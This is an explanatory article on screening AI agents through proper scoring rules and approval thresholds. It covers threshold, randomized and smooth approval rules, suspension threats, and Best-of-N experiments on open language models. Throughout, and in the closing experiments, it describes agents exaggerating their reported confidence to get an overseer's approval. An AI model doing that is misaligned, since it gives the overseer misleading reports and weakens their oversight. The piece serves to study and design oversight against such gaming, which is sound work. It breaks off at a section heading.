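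In Kartik's 2009 model of lying costs, which Skreta and Perez-Richet list as related work, the listener does not commit to a rule. The sender wants to seem to be a higher type than it is, and the listener infers the sender's type from its claim and responds accordingly. In the equilibria Kartik studies, senders inflate their claims. The listener can still tell the lower types apart, but the highest types all make the same claim because no higher one is available. The listener's response is graded because the listener wants to match its action to the sender's type.

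In later work by Frankel and Kartik, and by Ball, agents also differ in how good they are at gaming a score. Skreta and Perez-Richet explain that manipulation blurs the information in those models because of this difference. Lovén and Tarkoma avoid the problem by giving every agent the same known price of approval.

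## What happens when the prize is too large or unknown

The threshold of 0.7 sorts agents perfectly only if approval is worth 0.09 to every agent, the overseer knows this, and the overseer keeps to its rule. Unless a source is named, the figures below are calculations for the running example, which uses the Brier score, a break-even probability of 0.4, a stake of 1 and evenly spread types.

### When no threshold is high enough

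A break-even agent loses 0.36 by claiming certainty. If approval is worth more than that, the agent is willing to claim certainty to get it, and so are some agents that the overseer should refuse. If approval is worth 0.6, every type above 0.225 is willing to report 1, so even a threshold of 1 lets in the bad types between 0.225 and 0.4.

The limit on the prize falls quickly as mistakes become more serious. For an overseer with a break-even probability of 0.9, the limit is 0.1² = 0.01, so a prize of 0.09 is nine times the limit.

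A developer could fix this during training by giving accuracy more weight, which lowers the relative value of approval. The logarithmic score has no such limit, but the threshold may then have to be very close to 1. If approval is worth 5 in units of the logarithmic score, the reserve report is about 0.99992, which is useless to an overseer that reads confidence in whole percentages.

For an overseer that can't change the score or the prize, Lovén and Tarkoma propose approving only reports of 1, and only some of the time. If the prize is 0.6, the overseer approves 60% of these reports. Claiming certainty is then worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which equals the break-even agent's expected loss in score, so only types above 0.4 do it. This restores the correct cut-off, but the overseer also rejects 40% of the good agents and gains only 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.108. It would gain 0.165 by always approving reports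 of 1, because the bad types this lets in are mostly close to break-even and do little harm.

At a price of 1.0, the proposed rule approves 36% of claims of certainty and gains 0.065. Approving everyone without asking would gain 0.10.

Lovén and Tarkoma prove that their rule is the best of those that refuse almost every bad type. They leave open whether a rule that approves some bad types could do better. In this example, many such rules do better.

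### When it helps to leave approval to chance

Suppose the overseer still approves only reports of 1 but can choose the probability of approving them. If types are evenly spread, the best probability is 2.25 times the one Lovén and Tarkoma propose, capped at 1. For prizes between 0.36 and 0.81, the overseer should approve every claim of certainty. At a prize of 1.0, it should approve 81% of them, which keeps out types below 0.1 and gains the overseer 0.109. Above a prize of about 1.09, it does better by approving everyone.

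The overseer can do better still by giving other reports some chance of approval. Lovén and colleagues show this for a population with two types, using a rule with two levels of approval. Suppose the types are 0.2 and 0.8, equally common, and the prize is 1.0. Both types would claim certainty if that were the only way to get approved. But if the overseer approves any other report of at least 0.2 with probability 0.4, a type-0.2 agent expects 0.40 from telling the truth and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 from claiming certainty. It therefore tells the truth, and the overseer approves it 40% of the time instead of always. The overseer gains 0.16 per agent, compared with 0.10 for approving everyone.

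With evenly spread types and a price of 1.0, the best rule of this kind always approves a report of 1 and approves any other report with probability 0.41. It gains 0.139.

A smooth rule does slightly better. Suppose the prize is 0.6 and the overseer approves a report r with probability r². An agent of type p then does best by reporting p/0.4, or 1 if its type is above 0.4. The overseer always approves good agents, and approves a bad agent with probability (p/0.4)². For example, an agent of type 0.3 reports 0.75 and is approved 56% of the time, whereas under a threshold of 1 it would report 1 and always be approved. The smooth rule also sometimes approves very doubtful agents that the threshold would refuse, though it approves a type-0.1 agent only 6% of the time. The overseer's gain is 0.167, compared with at most 0.165 under any rule with a single jump.

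The same rule can handle a prize of 1.0 if the overseer first approves a random 40% of requests, regardless of the confidence agents report. Only 60% of the prize then depends on the report, so agents behave as if the prize were 0.6. The overseer gains an average of 0.10 on the requests approved at random and 0.167 on the rest, which gives 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.167 = 0.140 overall.

| Rule | Gain at price 0.6 | Gain at price 1.0 |
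|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Report 1 with probability 0.36/price, others never | 0.108 | 0.065 |
| Report 1 always, others never | 0.165 | 0.100 |
| Report 1 with the best probability, others never | 0.165 | 0.109 |
| Report 1 always, others with the best probability | 0.165 | 0.139 |
| Smooth rule based on r² | 0.167 | 0.140 |
| First-best screening | 0.180 | 0.180 |

This fits a remark by Lovén and colleagues that the best rule above the limit is in general not a step. They leave the general solution open.

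Randomizing approvals matters more when bad approvals do more harm. With a break-even probability of 0.9 and a price of 0.09, an overseer that always approves a report of 1 approves every type above 0.7 and loses 0.015 per agent, so it would do better to refuse everyone. If it approves a report of 1 only a quarter of the time, it gains 0.0009, less than a fifth of the 0.005 it could gain if it saw the agents' beliefs. Lovén and Tarkoma's proposed rule would gain 0.0006. It suits an overseer that must not approve bad types at all, even if that means refusing most of the good ones.

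### A threshold set for the wrong price

Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that the reserve report is only as accurate as the overseer's estimate of the prize for approval. The table shows what happens if the overseer sets the threshold at 0.7, expecting a prize of 0.09, but the true prize is different.

| True price | Largest exaggeration | Types approved | Loss compared with first-best |
|---|---|---|---|
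| 0.0225 | 0.15 | Above 0.55 | 0.011 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | Above 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.09 | 0.3 | Above 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 0.4 | Above 0.3 | 0.005 |
| 0.36 | 0.6 | Above 0.1 | 0.045 |

Small errors in the estimated price do little harm because they affect only types near break-even. But the overseer loses four times as much when the true price is four times the estimate as when it is a quarter of the estimate.

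The overseer can also go wrong by misjudging the score. In an example from Lovén and Tarkoma, the score penalizes exaggeration more heavily than the Brier score does, and the correct threshold is 0.622. An overseer that uses 0.7 instead loses 0.0036 because it refuses good agents with types up to about 0.48.

An overseer that knows how types are distributed could estimate the prize from the reports. If types are evenly spread and the threshold is 0.7, the share of agents that report exactly 0.7 equals the largest exaggeration, which is 20% if the prize is 0.04 and 40% if it is 0.16. The correct threshold is 0.4 plus that share. An overseer that already knows the prize doesn't need to know the distribution.

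### When agents value approval differently

Suppose half the agents have a prize of 0.04 and half a prize of 0.16, and the overseer cannot tell which is which. The best threshold is still 0.7, but the overseer then wrongly refuses some of the first group and wrongly approves some of the second. The average loss is 0.005.

A gradual rule is not necessarily safer than a threshold. Under one such rule, the ramp, the chance of approval rises from 0 at a report of 0.4 to 1 at a report of 0.7, in proportion to the square of the distance from 0.4. If every agent had a prize of 0.09, the ramp would work as well as the threshold. Agents with a prize of 0.16 respond to the ramp as they would to the threshold, because any exaggeration worth starting is worth continuing to 0.7, so the loss on them is again 0.005.

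Agents with a price of 0.04 raise their reports only partway up the ramp. An agent of type 0.5 reports 0.58, and the overseer approves it only 36% of the time. Only types above 0.567 are certain to be approved. The loss on this group is 0.007, which brings the average to 0.006, so the ramp does slightly worse than the threshold.

The result reverses if agents differ more widely. Suppose half the agents don't care about approval, and so report the truth, while the rest value it at 0.36. The best step threshold is again 0.7. It refuses honest agents with types between 0.4 and 0.7 and approves agents of the other kind with types as low as 0.1, for an average loss of 0.045. If the chance of approval instead rises linearly from 0 at a report of 0.3 to 1 at a report of 0.8, the average loss falls to 0.022, less than half the loss under the threshold.

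If types are evenly spread and the cut-offs for all groups stay between 0 and 1, the loss under the best threshold is half the variance of the largest exaggerations, so it grows quickly as agents become more varied. The gradual rule makes some mistakes with every group but avoids the large, certain ones.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies a more general version of this problem, in which data become less informative the more strongly decisions depend on them. It finds that a decision-maker should commit to underusing the data, because this keeps the data more informative and makes decisions more accurate.

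The straight-line rule also shows why the overseer must commit to its rule. A report of 0.7 is equally likely to come from an honest type-0.7 agent or from a type-0.34 agent that wants approval. Their average chance of success is 0.52, so the overseer would prefer to approve for certain, but the rule requires an 80% chance of approval. A report of 0.5 is equally likely to come from type 0.5 or type 0.14, which average 0.32. The overseer would prefer to refuse, but the rule requires a 40% chance of approval. If agents expected the overseer to depart from the rule in these cases, they would report differently.

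The value of approval may also vary with the task, and Lovén and colleagues show that a single threshold then can't always sort agents correctly. Suppose approval is worth 0.16 to an agent of type 0.35 and 0.04 to an agent of type 0.45. The first will report up to 0.75 and the second only up to 0.65, so any threshold that admits the better agent also admits the worse one. If the overseer can see which tasks an agent cares more about, it can sort both groups perfectly by setting a threshold of 0.8 where approval is worth 0.16 and 0.6 where it is worth 0.04. If it can't, both the agent's type and the value it places on approval are hidden, which makes screening much harder.

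### Checking only some of the reports

Another assumption is that every report gets a score. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies what a principal can do with fewer checks. Its example is a home exam that students grade themselves. The teacher can retest some students in class and wants each grade to match the student's competence as closely as possible. The grading rule should always make honesty a student's best strategy and never give an honest student less than they deserve.

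If a retest reveals competence exactly, the teacher can choose a cut-off such as 0.4 and give that grade, without a retest, to anyone who reports less. Above the cut-off, the chance of a retest rises with the reported competence, and a student caught lying gets the lowest possible grade. If that grade is 0, the teacher retests half of the students who report 0.8. A liar who reports 0.8 then expects a grade of 0.4, which any student can get by reporting 0.4 or less, so the liar gains nothing. With evenly spread competence, the teacher retests about 23% of students. If the teacher can give liars a grade of −1, this falls to about 10%.

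Meir and colleagues prove that, for every distribution of competence, no other scheme meeting their requirements can reduce both the retests and the excess in grades. For the distribution of scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, they calculate that the teacher could keep the average excess below 5% of the grade by retesting 20% of students.

An AI agent's results are a less reliable check on its reported confidence. An agent that honestly reports 0.9 still fails one time in ten, so a rule that punished every mismatch between report and result would punish honest agents. For the same reason, Meir and colleagues use scoring rules when retests are noisy, and require only that honest students get at least what they deserve on average.

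In their simplest scheme, a student who reports r faces a retest with probability r. Without a retest the grade is r + ¼, and with one it is twice the retest score minus ¾. A student of competence t expects

¼ + t² − (r − t)²

The last term is the Brier penalty for misreporting. A student with competence 0.5 who reports 0.7 loses 0.04 on average, the same as if the teacher had tested and scored everyone. If competence is evenly spread, the teacher retests only half the students. But grades are too high by 1/12 on average, and by as much as ¼ for the weakest and strongest students.

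More elaborate versions reduce both the excess and the number of retests, but need harsher penalties. Meir and colleagues do not prove that any of these schemes is optimal. They conjecture that if grades can't be negative, the teacher can't do better than choosing at random between testing everyone and giving everyone full marks.

They also describe a scheme for a teacher who knows how many students are at each level of competence. If too many students claim one or more levels, the teacher retests everyone who claimed the highest of those levels. In the only equilibrium, all the students tell the truth and the teacher retests nobody. Retesting when there are too many claims gives students a reason to tell the truth, but it requires a penalty that Lovén and Tarkoma do not give their overseer.

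These results suggest that an accuracy score could still work with fewer checks, which helps when refused actions are hard to test. But the agent would still have a separate interest in approval. A grade that matches competence is also the wrong goal for a yes-or-no decision, since an overseer wants to approve a type-0.5 agent every time, not half the time.

### An overseer that does not commit

Lovén and Tarkoma argue that the best sorting of types stays the same if the overseer does not fix its rule in advance, though the threshold may change. They also argue that no straight-line rule can produce this sorting in any equilibrium. Their argument assumes that an equilibrium exists, which they do not prove for the case where both sides move at once.

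In the running example, there are many equilibria when the overseer decides after reading each report. Suppose agents expect a threshold of 0.6. Types between 0.3 and 0.6 report 0.6, and their average is 0.45, so the overseer is willing to approve them as a group. If it assumes that any unexpected report between 0.3 and 0.6 comes from a bad agent, it will refuse that report, so the agents' expectations are correct. In this equilibrium, the overseer approves the bad types between 0.3 and 0.4.

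Any threshold from 0.55 to 0.7 can persist in this way. Below 0.55, the agents bunched at the threshold are too weak on average to approve. Above 0.7, some good types report the truth because exaggerating enough to reach the threshold isn't worth it, and the overseer would want to approve them. Without commitment, the overseer may therefore lose anywhere from 0 to 0.011, depending on what agents expect. The lower limit of 0.55 depends on how types are distributed, so the overseer can no longer ignore the distribution.

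Having the agent commit to its reports in advance would not help. Lovén and Tarkoma note that an agent choosing a report for every possible belief would choose the same exaggerations. Truthful reporting would need someone to block or cancel false reports. Lovén and colleagues prove that an agent bound in this way can report truthfully and hand doubtful tasks to a competent delegate, so that someone always carries out the best action, but they assume this enforcement rather than derive it from the agent's incentives.

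### Permission that the overseer can withdraw

An overseer usually deals with the same agent many times, so it can make future permission depend on past behaviour. Lovén and Tarkoma conjecture that the threat of losing permission would curb exaggeration, and they expect it to work better the more the agent values the future. They do not work out whether better detection would let the overseer use a less steep approval rule.

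To see what such a threat could achieve, suppose the agent just asks for permission when it wants it, and a new type is drawn for it on each task. The overseer approves every request, but after each failure it sends the next several tasks to a person. The agent values future approvals as much as present ones.

A cut-off of 0.4 requires suspensions that last about 5.6 tasks on average. The agent then gets approval on 60% of tasks while in good standing and is suspended half the time, so it averages 0.3 approvals per task. Each suspension reduces its expected total by about 1.67 approvals. A type-0.4 agent fails 60% of the time, so its expected loss from asking is 0.6 × 1.67 = 1 approval, equal to what it stands to gain.

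The value of approval cancels out of this calculation because the agent's gains and losses are both approvals. The same suspension works whether approval is worth 0.09 or 1.0, so the overseer doesn't need to know the value. The overseer reacts to every failure, so it also doesn't have to detect exaggeration, which could take dozens of outcomes. But it does need to know how agent types are distributed.

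The overseer sorts agents perfectly half the time, but suspensions make it review everything the other half, so it gains 0.09, less than the 0.10 from approving everyone. The threat of suspension is more useful when bad approvals do more harm. With a break-even probability of 0.9, the suspension has to last 200 tasks, and the overseer gains 0.0025, half of what it could gain if it saw the agents' beliefs. This is still more than twice the 0.0009 it gains from approving a quarter of the agents that claim certainty at a price of 0.09.

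This depends on the agent giving weight to later tasks. If training rewards each task separately, a suspension doesn't penalize the agent, so it will ask for permission every time.

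## When the overseer needs the probability itself

An overseer that only approves or refuses can discard the report once it has decided. Lovén and Tarkoma distinguish such uses from others by whether anyone's payoff depends on the reported number or only on the approval. Payoffs depend only on the approval when an overseer lets an AI agent act without review, or when a marketplace admits a participant on a self-reported capability score and then discards the score. They depend on the number itself when a clinician reads a triage score, someone averages a pool of forecasts, or a probability sets an insurance premium or a capital charge.

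### What bunching at 0.7 destroys

In the running example, the threshold of 0.7 sorts agents perfectly, but every type between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7. An overseer who sees only that report can't tell where in this range the agent's belief lies. If types are evenly spread, the average belief behind the report is 0.55.

Suppose the agent recommends treatments and a hospital starts any treatment that the agent reports has at least a 0.7 chance of success. A clinician with frail patients would treat them only if the chance were above 0.6. Among patients whose treatment is reported at 0.7, she would treat all of them if she took the report at face value and none if she corrected it to 0.55, although a third have a chance above 0.6.

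An insurer that covers a loss of 1 whenever the action fails would charge 0.30 for a report of 0.7, but its average claim would be 0.45. If it raised the premium to 0.45 to cover that, a customer of type 0.65, whose expected loss is only 0.35, may refuse to pay, which leaves the insurer with the worse risks.

Averaging the reports doesn't help either. Five agents with beliefs of 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 all report 0.7, so their average report is also 0.7. Their errors don't cancel, as independent errors tend to, because all five agents exaggerate in the same direction.

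Lovén and Tarkoma prove that every approval rule that achieves first-best screening bunches these types, so replacing the step with the ramp does not recover their beliefs. A gentler slope recovers some of them but leads to some wrong decisions. Suppose the chance of approval rises in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.24 to 1 at 0.74. By the same calculation as for earlier rules, types between 0.195 and 0.65 add 0.09 to their belief, types between 0.65 and 0.74 report 0.74, and all others tell the truth. The overseer can then recover the belief behind any report between 0.285 and 0.74 by subtracting 0.09.

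| Approval rule | Overseer's gain | Beliefs lost in a bunch |
|---|---|---|
| Step at 0.7 | 0.180 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Line from 0.24 to 0.74 | 0.170 | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| Probability equal to the report | 0.137 | 0.955 to 1 |

For straight lines like these, the width of the bunch is 0.045 times the slope. At the critical slope, 6.67 here, the width reaches 0.3 and the bunch covers the range from 0.4 to 0.7. An overseer that shares its reports with other readers may therefore prefer the middle rule, which loses about 6% of the gain but keeps most of the beliefs.

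### Three ways to get the beliefs back

The overseer could ask someone who gains nothing from approval. Lovén and Tarkoma note that a strictly proper score is then enough to make the report honest, but an overseer cannot use this remedy while it screens an agent on the agent's own report. They see the same conflict in credit rating agencies and financial auditors. An outsider may also know less than the agent. The overseer could instead ask the agent for two numbers, one for approval and another that only the clinician or insurer sees, and score each separately. The agent would have no reason to inflate the private number, as long as it doesn't care about the treatment or the premium.

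Charging for approval also makes reports true, but the charge must match what approval is worth to the agent. If approval is worth 0.09 and the overseer charges 0.08, the agent still gains 0.01 from approval and will exaggerate by up to 0.1 to get it. With a threshold of 0.4, types between 0.3 and 0.4 all report 0.4. Undercharging by a ninth thus leaves a third of the original exaggeration. If the overseer charges 0.10, types between 0.4 and 0.5 report just under 0.4 to avoid approval.

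The remaining remedy is to correct the reports. This works wherever different beliefs lead to different reports and the approval rule is smooth. For a report that is not at a corner or an end of the range, the reader can solve the earlier first-order condition for the agent's belief:

belief = r − (γ/β)·q′(r) / G″(r)

Under the Brier score, a linear rule needs only the constant correction described earlier. If the chance of approval is r² instead, and agents value approval at 0.09, a type-p agent reports p/0.91, so the reader multiplies reports below 1 by 0.91. Both corrections require knowing how much agents value approval. When the approval probability equals the report, a reader who assumes a value of 0.09 subtracts 0.045. If the true value is 0.16, agents add 0.08, and the corrected figure is still 0.035 too high.

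### One bet for every cut-off

Even an agent with no interest in approval will reveal its exact belief only if every false report lowers its expected score. The curve G, the honest agent's expected score, must therefore be strictly convex. If G were straight between 0.5 and 0.6, every report in between would correspond to the same line and so receive the same score for each outcome. An agent whose belief is 0.55 could then report 0.51 or 0.59 without lowering its expected score.

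Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, gives the representation mentioned earlier, in which weighted threshold penalties add up to a proper score. Apart from an amount that the report cannot affect, each penalty works like a bet that wins 1 − t if the action succeeds and loses t if it fails. An agent with belief p expects to gain p − t from the bet, so the bet is favorable exactly when p is above the cut-off t. Reporting r amounts to accepting every bet with a cut-off below r. When G is smooth, the weight at cut-off t is G″(t), the curvature of G at that point. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares this representation to the way a Fourier transform builds a signal out of simple waves.

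The bets also explain the misreporting cost. A type-0.5 agent that reports 0.7 accepts all the bets with cut-offs between 0.5 and 0.7, which it doesn't want. It expects to lose t − 0.5 on each, or 0.1 on average. Under the Brier score the weight is 2 at every cut-off, so the total loss is 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04, the square of the exaggeration. For any smooth score,

D(p, r) = ∫ₚʳ (t − p)·G″(t) dt

A score with only three bets, at cut-offs of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, shows what is missing when the collection has gaps.

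| Report | Bets accepted | Payment after success | Payment after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Above 0.8 | all three | 1.2 | −1.8 |

An agent of type 0.65 expects 0.25 from one bet, 0.30 from two and 0.15 from three, so it chooses two bets by reporting a value between 0.6 and 0.8. An agent of type 0.75 expects 0.35, 0.50 and 0.45, so it also chooses two. The score separates type 0.59 from type 0.61 but not type 0.61 from type 0.79. An agent near a cut-off also has little incentive to report on the correct side of it, since an agent of type 0.59 expects to lose only 0.01 by accepting the second bet.

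Adding more bets narrows the gaps between them. Ninety-nine bets, one at each whole percentage from 1% to 99%, would reveal the belief to within one percentage point. Revealing it exactly requires bets with no gaps between them.

Each cut-off can also represent a user who makes a decision at that probability. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* describes a proper score as a weighted average, across all decision thresholds, of what users lose by acting on the forecast. The overseer in the running example needs only the bet at 0.4, and the clinician needs one at 0.6. The insurer needs all of them, because any change in the probability changes its premium.

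This matters when someone has to choose between forecasters. The ordinary error rate counts only how often a forecast is on the wrong side of one half, while a Murphy diagram plots a forecaster's average loss at every cut-off. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* points out that a forecaster with a lower loss at every cut-off is better under every proper score. If two curves cross, each forecaster is better under some proper scores, so the choice depends on which decisions matter most.

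Measures that depend only on how a forecaster ranks cases can hide such differences. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) credits Hand with showing that, for calibrated forecasts, a popular ranking measure called the area under the ROC curve is equivalent to averaging losses over an undesirable mix of error costs. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey note that, for AI agents, decisions to defer or hand over to a human depend on the probabilities and not only on their order. If an agent halved all its reported probabilities, the ranking would stay the same, but an overseer with a fixed threshold would approve far fewer actions.

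### Where smoothness is needed

The only unavoidable requirement is on the score, which must put some weight on cut-offs between any two beliefs, however close, to reward the exact probability. This is slightly weaker than smoothness, because the payments may still jump. For example, a score could consist of a bet at every fraction between 0 and 1, with weights that add up to a finite total. Its payments jump at every fraction, but it is strictly proper because some fraction lies between any two beliefs. A finite number of bets would not be enough.

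A smooth approval rule is sometimes convenient. If the overseer cannot charge for approval and other people read the agent's reports, a smooth rule lets readers recover more of the agent's beliefs from them.

Smoothness doesn't matter for the approval decision alone if the overseer knows the price of approval and that price is within the limit described earlier, or if the overseer can charge the full value of approval. With that charge, the score can also be a single bet, unless someone wants the probability itself.

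### When the agent has to investigate

So far we have assumed that the agent knows its chance of success without effort. If it has to run tests or read documents to find out, the score must also reward it enough to do so. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) look for the proper score under which investigating raises a forecaster's expected payment the most, with every payment between 0 and 1. The problem came from classrooms where students predict the marks that staff will give their classmates' work.

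For a single forecast, a score with one cut-off at the average belief before the investigation is provably best. The principal needs to know this prior average but not what the investigation might reveal. An honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against their belief, is a V with its point at the prior average.

Suppose the prior is 0.5 and an investigation moves the belief to 0.3 or 0.7, with equal chances. The best score gives the forecaster 1 if the outcome falls on the side of one half that she named. She expects a score of 0.5 without investigating and 0.7 if she investigates, so she will put in effort worth up to 0.2. Under a Brier score that ranges from 0 to 1, she would put in effort worth only up to 0.04.

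Investigating helps the forecaster with a bet only if it might change whether she accepts it, so bets with cut-offs below 0.3 or above 0.7 give her no reason to investigate. The bet at 0.5 gives her the strongest reason, because she is least able to judge it in advance. The Brier score spreads its weight over all the cut-offs, so most of the weight falls on bets that give her no reason to investigate.

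Li and colleagues show that whenever the best score creates an incentive of c, the quadratic score creates at least c². The example is this worst case, with incentives of 0.2 and 0.04. The ratio between the two incentives shrinks when investigation reveals more. If investigation settled the outcome completely, they would be 0.5 and 0.25. Li and colleagues also show that if the principal doesn't know the prior, no other score can improve on the quadratic score's worst case by more than a factor of 32.

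This result conflicts with using curvature to penalize lies. With a single bet at 0.5, the break-even agent in the running example loses nothing by reporting 0.49 and loses 0.2 by reporting anything above 0.5. No report makes it lose exactly 0.09, so there is no reserve report. If the overseer approves reports above 0.5, the types above 0.455 get approved instead of those above 0.4. The overseer loses only 0.0015 from this because the two cut-offs are close together. With a break-even probability of 0.8, the same rule would do worse than refusing everyone.

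Lovén and Tarkoma explain that the two papers change different things. Li and colleagues choose the score, which is the only thing that influences the forecaster. In the approval problem, the score is fixed, and its curvature makes the penalty grow with the size of the exaggeration.

Li and colleagues point out that adding a tiny amount of a strictly proper score makes their rule strictly proper too, but that would not be enough for screening. If the Brier score made up 1% of the total, an agent with a belief of 0.6 could claim certainty and lose only 0.0016 in expected score, far less than approval is worth.

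A more even mixture can serve both purposes. For example, the Brier score could have a weight of 80% and the single bet at 0.5 a weight of 20%. The break-even agent then loses 0.8 × 0.0625 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.09 by reporting 0.65, so a threshold of 0.65 achieves first-best screening. The score's incentive to investigate also rises, from 0.04 to 0.072.

Approval weakens this incentive, because an agent that doesn't investigate can report 0.65 and still be approved. With this effect included, the agent would spend up to 0.045 on investigating, compared with 0.035 under the plain Brier score and a threshold of 0.7. The overseer benefits when the agent investigates. Approving only agents that then believe 0.7 gains the overseer 0.15 on average, compared with 0.10 for approving an agent that still believes 0.5.

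In some settings, other rules are better than the V shape. According to Li and colleagues, Osband found in 1989 that a quadratic score was optimal, under his constraints, for a forecaster who can reduce the variance of a forecast. In a 2026 model by Wu, where the aim is to make the agent's information as precise as possible, the best rule pays the whole budget if the report is close enough to the outcome and nothing otherwise.

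### Several forecasts at once

Averaging scores across many forecasts can leave a forecaster little reason to investigate. Suppose a student reviews ten items, each equally likely to be right or wrong, and careful reading has a one in ten chance of settling each item. If the teacher pays her the average of her ten scores, reading raises her expected payment by 0.05. Li and colleagues propose letting the student read all ten items and then choose which one counts. Reading then gives her a 65% chance of knowing at least one answer and raises her expected payment by 0.33.

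This is the best possible score when the possible beliefs are symmetric around the prior, and a score of this form always achieves at least an eighth of the best possible incentive. But it rewards only one forecast, and considers only which side of the prior that forecast is on. A teacher can use it to get students to read carefully, but it is of little use for getting ten accurate probabilities from them.

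Raghu, Pandey and Pandey consider an agent that restates its chance of success at every step of a task. They give each step a strictly proper score and add up the scores. The total is strictly proper for the whole series of reports if the evaluator fixes a positive weight for every step in advance.

Approval also becomes harder when it depends on several probabilities. Suppose an agent reports the chance that a change works and the chance that it is secure, each report gets a Brier score, and the agent would give up 0.09 of its total score to be approved. If the overseer wants the average of the two beliefs to be at least 0.4, it can require an average report of about 0.61. This sorts agents correctly except near the ends of the range.

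If the overseer wants both beliefs to be at least 0.4, requiring two reports of 0.7 is too strict. An agent that believes 0.45 on both counts would have to exaggerate twice, for a total penalty of 0.125, so it gives up on approval. Accepting lower reports would let in agents with one belief below 0.4. Lovén and Tarkoma describe this as rounding the corners of the approved region. With scores other than Brier's, the penalty also depends on which probability the agent exaggerates, and they leave open how steep a gradual rule would have to be.

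Schervish's method of building scores from simple bets does not extend to a single event with three or more possible outcomes. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) cites proofs from the 1970s that, for such events, every proper score is arbitrarily close to one that is not a mixture of other scores. Therefore, no short list of basic bets is enough to build all the others.

### Agents that dislike risk

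All these scores assume that the agent cares only about its average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 0.75 chance of success and is paid 100 × (1 − squared error). If he reports 0.75, he receives 93.75 after a success and 43.75 after a failure, or 81.25 on average. If he reports 0.5, he receives 75 for certain, which he will prefer if he dislikes risk enough.

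A less cautious analyst stops partway. Liu and Saona measure caution by a number θ, where an amount of money z is worth −e^(−θz) to the agent. With payments between 0 and 1 and θ = 1, an even chance of winning 1 is worth a certain 0.38. Under the Brier score, such an agent chooses r so that

p/(1 − p) = r/(1 − r) × e^(θ(2r − 1))

An agent with a belief of 0.75 therefore reports about 0.68, and one with a belief of 0.25 reports about 0.32. Different beliefs produce different reports, so a reader who knows θ can work out the agent's belief from its report.

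Caution also shifts the cut-off of a single bet. A bet that pays 0.6 for success and costs 0.4 for failure has a positive expected payoff for any agent with a belief above 0.4, but if θ = 1, only agents with a belief above 0.52 will accept it. Raising the payment for success to about 1.34 would restore the cut-off to 0.4. Liu and Saona's general solution is to choose payments so that the agent's utility, rather than its money, follows a proper score.

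To elicit the probability itself, the overseer needs to know how cautious the agent is, which is measured by θ. A rule that has to be proper for every θ provably can do little more than have the agent report which outcome is more likely and pay it a higher amount when it is right. The exceptions are payments that ignore the report and some freedom in how to pay claims of certainty. Without knowing θ, the overseer therefore can't use a cut-off of 0.4 or reward the agent for reporting the exact probability.

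When investigation is costly, the best score for a cautious agent still has two pieces that meet at the prior, but the payments depend on the agent's degree of caution, θ. In one example, a signal moves the agent's belief from 0.5 to 0.25 or 0.75, and the agent receives 1 if its report is on the correct side of 0.5, so reports of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 earn the same. A risk-neutral agent would spend up to 0.25 on the signal. An agent with θ of about 0.69 would spend up to 0.263, because the signal also makes the payment less uncertain. For extremely cautious agents the amount falls towards zero, because even with the signal they have a 25% chance of receiving nothing.

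Liu and Saona cite Lambert for a way to elicit exact probabilities without knowing the agent's attitude to risk. The agent's score sets its chance of winning a fixed prize. The analyst who believes the probability is 0.75 then has an 81.25% chance of winning if he reports 0.75 and a 75% chance if he reports 0.5. He prefers the higher chance of the same prize however much he dislikes risk.

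## What experiments find with language models and people

Agents that want approval would be expected to bunch their reports at a step threshold. Lovén and colleagues looked for this bunching in language models. They used a program that chooses among a model's answers to represent an agent that chooses its report.

### Choosing the best of 32 answers

They gave 100 tasks to Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model: 40 arithmetic problems, 30 factual questions and 30 programming exercises. They sampled 32 answers per task in each of five runs. They measured confidence in each answer by averaging the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (word fragments) it wrote. In an earlier attempt they had asked the model to state its confidence, but it stated 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest.

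A program then gave each answer the Brier score of its confidence, plus a bonus if the confidence reached a threshold, and kept the answer with the highest total. This method, Best-of-N selection, replaces training here, and the bonus represents what an agent gains from approval.

Lovén and colleagues varied the number of answers from 1 to 32, the bonus from 0 to 4 and the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 540 configurations. They estimated the model's true chance of success on each task from 20 separate attempts. That estimate was below the 0.7 threshold on 72 of the 100 tasks.

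All five of their predictions held. The effect sizes are differences in standard deviations.

| Prediction | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus makes the selected confidences less accurate | Squared error 41% higher with a bonus of 4 than with none | 1.10 |
| Exaggeration grows with the bonus | Rank correlation of 0.89 | not given |
| Confidences gather just above the threshold | 66% within 0.1 above it on hard tasks, against 19% without selection | not given |
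| Exaggeration is concentrated on tasks below the threshold | 59 times as large there | 5.35 |
| Without a bonus, selection improves accuracy | Squared error halved | 1.31 |

The difference of 5.35 between hard and easy tasks is inflated. Lovén and colleagues explain that the calculation counts every answer as a separate observation, although many answers belong to the same task, and that exaggeration on the easier tasks is close to zero by construction. The difference also has little to do with approval. It was even larger, at 6.47, when they picked answers at random, because the model is overconfident on hard tasks regardless of approval. The other four effects disappeared under random selection.

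All five predictions held again in a repeat of the whole experiment with Gemma 2 and Yi, two open models with about 9 billion parameters each. The bonus's effect on accuracy was 0.76 for Gemma and 1.06 for Yi. The evidence that exaggeration grows with the bonus was weaker than for Qwen, but still statistically significant.

### How much the design settles in advance

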